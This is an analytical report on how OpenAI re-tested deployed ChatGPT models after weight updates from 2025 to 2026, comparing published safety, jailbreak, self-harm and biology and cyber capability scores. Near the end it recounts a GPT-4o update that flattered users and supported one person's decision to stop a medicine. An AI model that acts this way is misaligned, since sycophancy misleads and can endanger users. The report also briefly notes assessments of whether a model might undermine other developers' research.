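A classifier can reduce the risk from each user and still increase the total risk if the developer relies on it to admit many more people. Suppose 1,000 vetted people use a model without a classifier, and one of them misuses it. The developer adds a classifier that stops 95 per cent of malicious users, then opens the model to 10 million people. If one in 100,000 is malicious, 100 will try to misuse the model and five will succeed, up from one before, even though the classifier works as intended and the weights have not changed.

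New classifiers allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, though they would not have justified publishing the weights. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, a slightly weaker model, to a limited set of partners because of its cyber capabilities. For the public release, Anthropic also had to expand its alignment risk assessment to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments, which it had not considered for Mythos Preview. It judged that Fable 5 did not significantly raise either risk above the level for Opus 4.8, which was already public. This required a new risk assessment, but not new measurements of what the weights could do.

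## Published records of updates to deployed models

Developers also change the weights of models already in use, and OpenAI has published before-and-after scores for several of these updates. The scores give some idea of how a safety-motivated change affects a deployed chatbot and which tests a developer repeats.

### The October 2025 update for people in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to recognise signs of distress more reliably and guide people towards real-world help. More than 170 mental health experts contributed to the work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out 24 days later and compares the new version with the one from 15 August. All figures below are percentages. The first six rows show the share of answers that a grading model judged to be within OpenAI's content policies.

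| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 92.6 | 95.7 |
| Attack planning, with images | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SimpleQA: correct answers | 46 | 44 |
| SimpleQA: hallucinations (lower is better) | 49 | 52 |

The new version did better in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content and worse in the other, extremism. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in the extremism test, but if there were about 120, the drop would amount to a single answer. Scores rose for all four groups of jailbreak prompts and fell by half a point or less on two of the six image tests.

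OpenAI created the tests for mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT) for this update, so it had released the August version without them. It built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new version can improve on those cases while getting worse on others that the tests leave out, so the scores may overstate the improvement. Policy-breaking answers on the mental health test fell by about 90 per cent, but OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its desired behaviour fell by 65 to 80 per cent.

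SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, gave the clearest sign of a side effect. With that many questions, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 2-point fall in correct answers could be chance, but the 3-point rise in hallucinations is less likely to be. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's fast model scored 46 for correct answers and 47 for hallucinations at launch, compared with 44 and 52 for its predecessor, GPT-4o. The October version's scores match GPT-4o's, so on this test the update erased GPT-5's gain over GPT-4o. The loss may matter less in ChatGPT, which can search the web.

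Under an exemption based on effect, this update would pass if the rule allowed hallucinations to rise by 5 points and fail if it allowed only 2. A developer that chose the limit after seeing the scores could get either result.

Mint's *OpenAI routes sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant to offer more thoughtful responses* reported that, with the update, OpenAI would also send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant. For users whose conversations would otherwise have gone to a different model, the relevant comparison is between that model and the new version of Instant, but the addendum compares only the two versions of Instant.

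### GPT-5's classification and the missing capability tests

OpenAI published no tests for dangerous capabilities for the October update. It may have run some privately, but skipping them would probably not have violated its own framework.

GPT-5 launched as a system with a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for hard ones. As a precaution, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The introduction to the system card does not apply this classification to the fast model, which OpenAI updated in October.

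If the fast model was below High, OpenAI could rely on its presumption that fine-tuning such a model ordinarily requires no extra protection, and the published results don't suggest a large increase in capability. If OpenAI treated the fast model as High too, new safeguard tests mattered more than new capability tests. The published jailbreak tests covered crime, violence, hate and sexual content, but included no separate result for biology.

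In either case, the update doesn't seem to have met OpenAI's formal triggers for retesting, a fairly low standard that depended mainly on gains in capability. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework lets OpenAI's chief executive decide whether evaluations take place at all. The framework gives a board committee oversight of decisions about safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone on the committee considered the October update.

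### How the October gains fared in GPT-5.1

Less than six weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model did slightly worse than the October version on mental health, emotional reliance, sexual content and violent content. It still did better than the August version in every category. An update made for a different purpose had therefore undone a little of the safety improvement. OpenAI noticed because it had added the new mental health and emotional reliance tests to its standard pre-release checks.

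OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High for biological and chemical risk and kept the corresponding safeguards, without publishing new biology scores. The only biology threshold left to test for was "Critical", the next level up. For cyber capability and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints and concluded that the models had no plausible chance of reaching High.

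### Capability tests for the August 2026 update

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. It optimised the new Sol for everyday chat and presented the update as more capable. The July versions remained in its coding product, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the same time.

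OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes far more capability testing than the October addendum. The company measured capability at the models' highest reasoning effort, to get closer to their best performance, and behaviour at the lowest, which most people use. This division is sensible, but the behavioural scores may not apply when paying users choose a higher setting.

OpenAI uses four biology tests to judge whether a model is at the High level. Sol and Luna each exceeded the threshold on three and fell short on the fourth, a test of correcting laboratory protocols, where Sol scored 44 per cent against a threshold of 54. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, OpenAI also calculated a second score that counted refusals and partial safe answers as correct. Luna's second score was 83 per cent, just above the 80 per cent threshold.

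The tests for the Critical level allow the most direct comparison with July.

| Test for Critical biological capability | Threshold | July Sol | August Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying which designed proteins bind to a target | 30% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Designing DNA sequences better than a free tool does | 90% | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Predicting how well variants of a virus's shell package | 0.600 | 0.529 | Not run |

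The DNA test has 550 tasks, so a difference of about 1 point could easily be due to chance. Neither score is evidence that the update raised Sol's ability to design dangerous biological agents.

OpenAI skipped the virus-shell test because its rule requires a majority of the three tests to exceed their thresholds, and Sol had already fallen short on the other two. The third result could not have changed the classification. But the skipped test was the one most likely to provide early warning about a later model, since July Sol had reached 88 per cent of the threshold on it, compared with about 25 and 15 per cent on the others.

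OpenAI also skipped the tests for AI self-improvement. It said this was because Sol performed similarly to the July version, which had been below High, on "several intelligence evaluations". This is an exemption based on effect, in which cheap general tests replace expensive specialised ones. It could work well, but OpenAI did not name the general tests or publish a limit on how far the scores could differ. OpenAI gave this explanation only for Sol, although Luna was presumably less likely to reach High.

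For cyber capability, OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints. Sol solved 97 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles. It also completed 10 of 12 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, and Luna completed 8 of 13. OpenAI classified both as High but below Critical. It applied these results to the released models on the grounds that it had added no new training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" after the checkpoints. This argument relies partly on the purpose of the later training, not its effects. That may be reasonable for a short final stage of training, but comparing the checkpoints directly with the released models would have given stronger evidence. The hacking puzzles would be poorly suited to that comparison because Sol's score left almost no room for improvement.

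OpenAI compared the August models' own refusals with those of the July models. On severe biological requests, 95.4 per cent of August Sol's answers were safe, compared with 94.3 per cent for July Sol. The update also relied on the classifiers and monitors from July, and OpenAI referred readers to the earlier system card for details of these. OpenAI published no new results for the classifiers that read the model's internal activity, though it may have checked that they still worked on the August versions.

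### A self-harm regression that appeared only offline

The August update did worse on one important behavioural test, in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm and adapt to the model's answers. Graders record the percentage of the model's messages that comply with policy. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.7 per cent after an update in June. August Sol scored 90.1 per cent, a statistically significant fall, and the share of messages that broke the policy tripled from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. Luna scored 91.1 per cent.

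Sol's score barely changed on a simpler test that grades only the final answer in a fixed conversation (93.7 per cent before and 93.4 per cent after). If OpenAI had used only that test, it would have missed the problem. The fall in the long-conversation score also undid more than half of the recent improvement over GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 85.2 per cent after its May update.

OpenAI also measured the new models' behaviour with real users in online experiments. It saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, released the update, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

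The online result is reassuring, but it may be weak evidence about rare failures. In November 2025, OpenAI had explained that its online measurements have wide error bars because undesirable responses are extremely rare and the experiments are relatively small. Suppose the old version gives such a response in one conversation in 10,000, the new version does so three times as often, and each takes part in 20,000 conversations. The expected counts would be two and six, a difference that chance could easily hide. OpenAI did not publish the size of its August experiments.

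However, the long conversations are deliberately difficult and unrepresentative, so the true rate of harm may hardly have changed. A developer can reasonably use live data to judge how common a problem is. But when the possible harm is suicide, a significant offline regression seems reason enough to look for a fix before release, unless the update also removes a comparable danger.

Some of OpenAI's other reassurances are weaker than they sound. On a test about eating disorders for users under 18, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 63.5 per cent after its June update and August Sol scored 80.8 per cent. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on these tests, which suggests that they contain few conversations or that scores vary a lot between runs. OpenAI might also have reported a 17-point fall as not significant.

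Sol's score for sexual content fell significantly, from 97.0 to 91.4 per cent, and OpenAI applied an extra safeguard outside the model to keep graphic material from users. This may protect users adequately, but a later change to that safeguard could expose a weakness in the model.

### Less flattery and more factual errors in GPT-6 Luna

In October 2026, OpenAI changed the model behind free ChatGPT again to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version of GPT-6 Luna, dated 29 October, made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. The new version still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna.

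Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, also fell, from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on the harder version fell from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI adjusts these scores to offset the advantage of longer answers. If OpenAI used the same adjustment as in August, the unadjusted HealthBench score fell by about 4.5 points, because the new answers were 12 per cent shorter and so lost fewer points for length. The score on a mental health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7, a drop of about twice the likely standard error of the difference.

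Reducing flattery could count as a safety aim, since a model that agrees with everything may encourage dangerous decisions. Shortening answers is mostly for convenience. Because the update combined both aims, readers can't tell from the published scores which one caused the errors. Infobae also cites the news site Mixed, which complained that OpenAI gave no comparative results for the reduction in flattery. People who use free ChatGPT therefore have evidence of the drawbacks but not of the main safety benefit.

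The repeated tests that Infobae describes cover factual accuracy, health and mental health. OpenAI classified the new version as High for cyber and biological capability and kept the safeguards from 7 October. Infobae's account includes no new capability scores, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI repeated the capability tests or carried over the classification.

OpenAI's concern about flattery dates from April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. One person reported that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI had given too much weight to immediate feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. The update wasn't safety-motivated, but whatever checks OpenAI ran before release did not stop it. For GPT-5, the company measured sycophancy directly and used the score in training. In early experiments with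 real users, OpenAI found that the fast GPT-5 model was 69 per cent less sycophantic with free users than GPT-4o was.

### Gaps in the published record

An outsider cannot reliably track how ChatGPT has changed by comparing these tables. GPT-5 Instant scored 92.5 per cent on extremism in October 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score in August 2026, but OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because it changes its policies, graders and test sets. A long series of small losses could therefore be hard to spot even if OpenAI published results for every update.

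Published scores also contain mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the test. The company deserves credit for recording the correction, but an outsider with only the original scores would have had little chance of finding the error. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's August claims of better factual accuracy lacked independent verification.

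OpenAI chooses which updates to document and which results to include. In 2025, it promised to publish its findings on severe risks "with each frontier model release", but a safety update to an existing model may not count as such a release. If an addendum has no biology score, OpenAI may have skipped the test or run it without publishing the result. The records all come from OpenAI, and other developers may test their updates differently. Anthropic's accounts of its changes to Fable 5's safeguards concern classifiers, so they are little help in judging updates to a model's weights.

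The August 2026 system card does at least list the capability tests that OpenAI left out and explain why. Readers can object to leaving out the virus-shell test only because OpenAI disclosed the omission, the July score and the threshold. The October 2025 addendum does not explain its missing capability tests. One sentence explaining each omission would have taken OpenAI very little effort and let outsiders judge whether the earlier results still applied.
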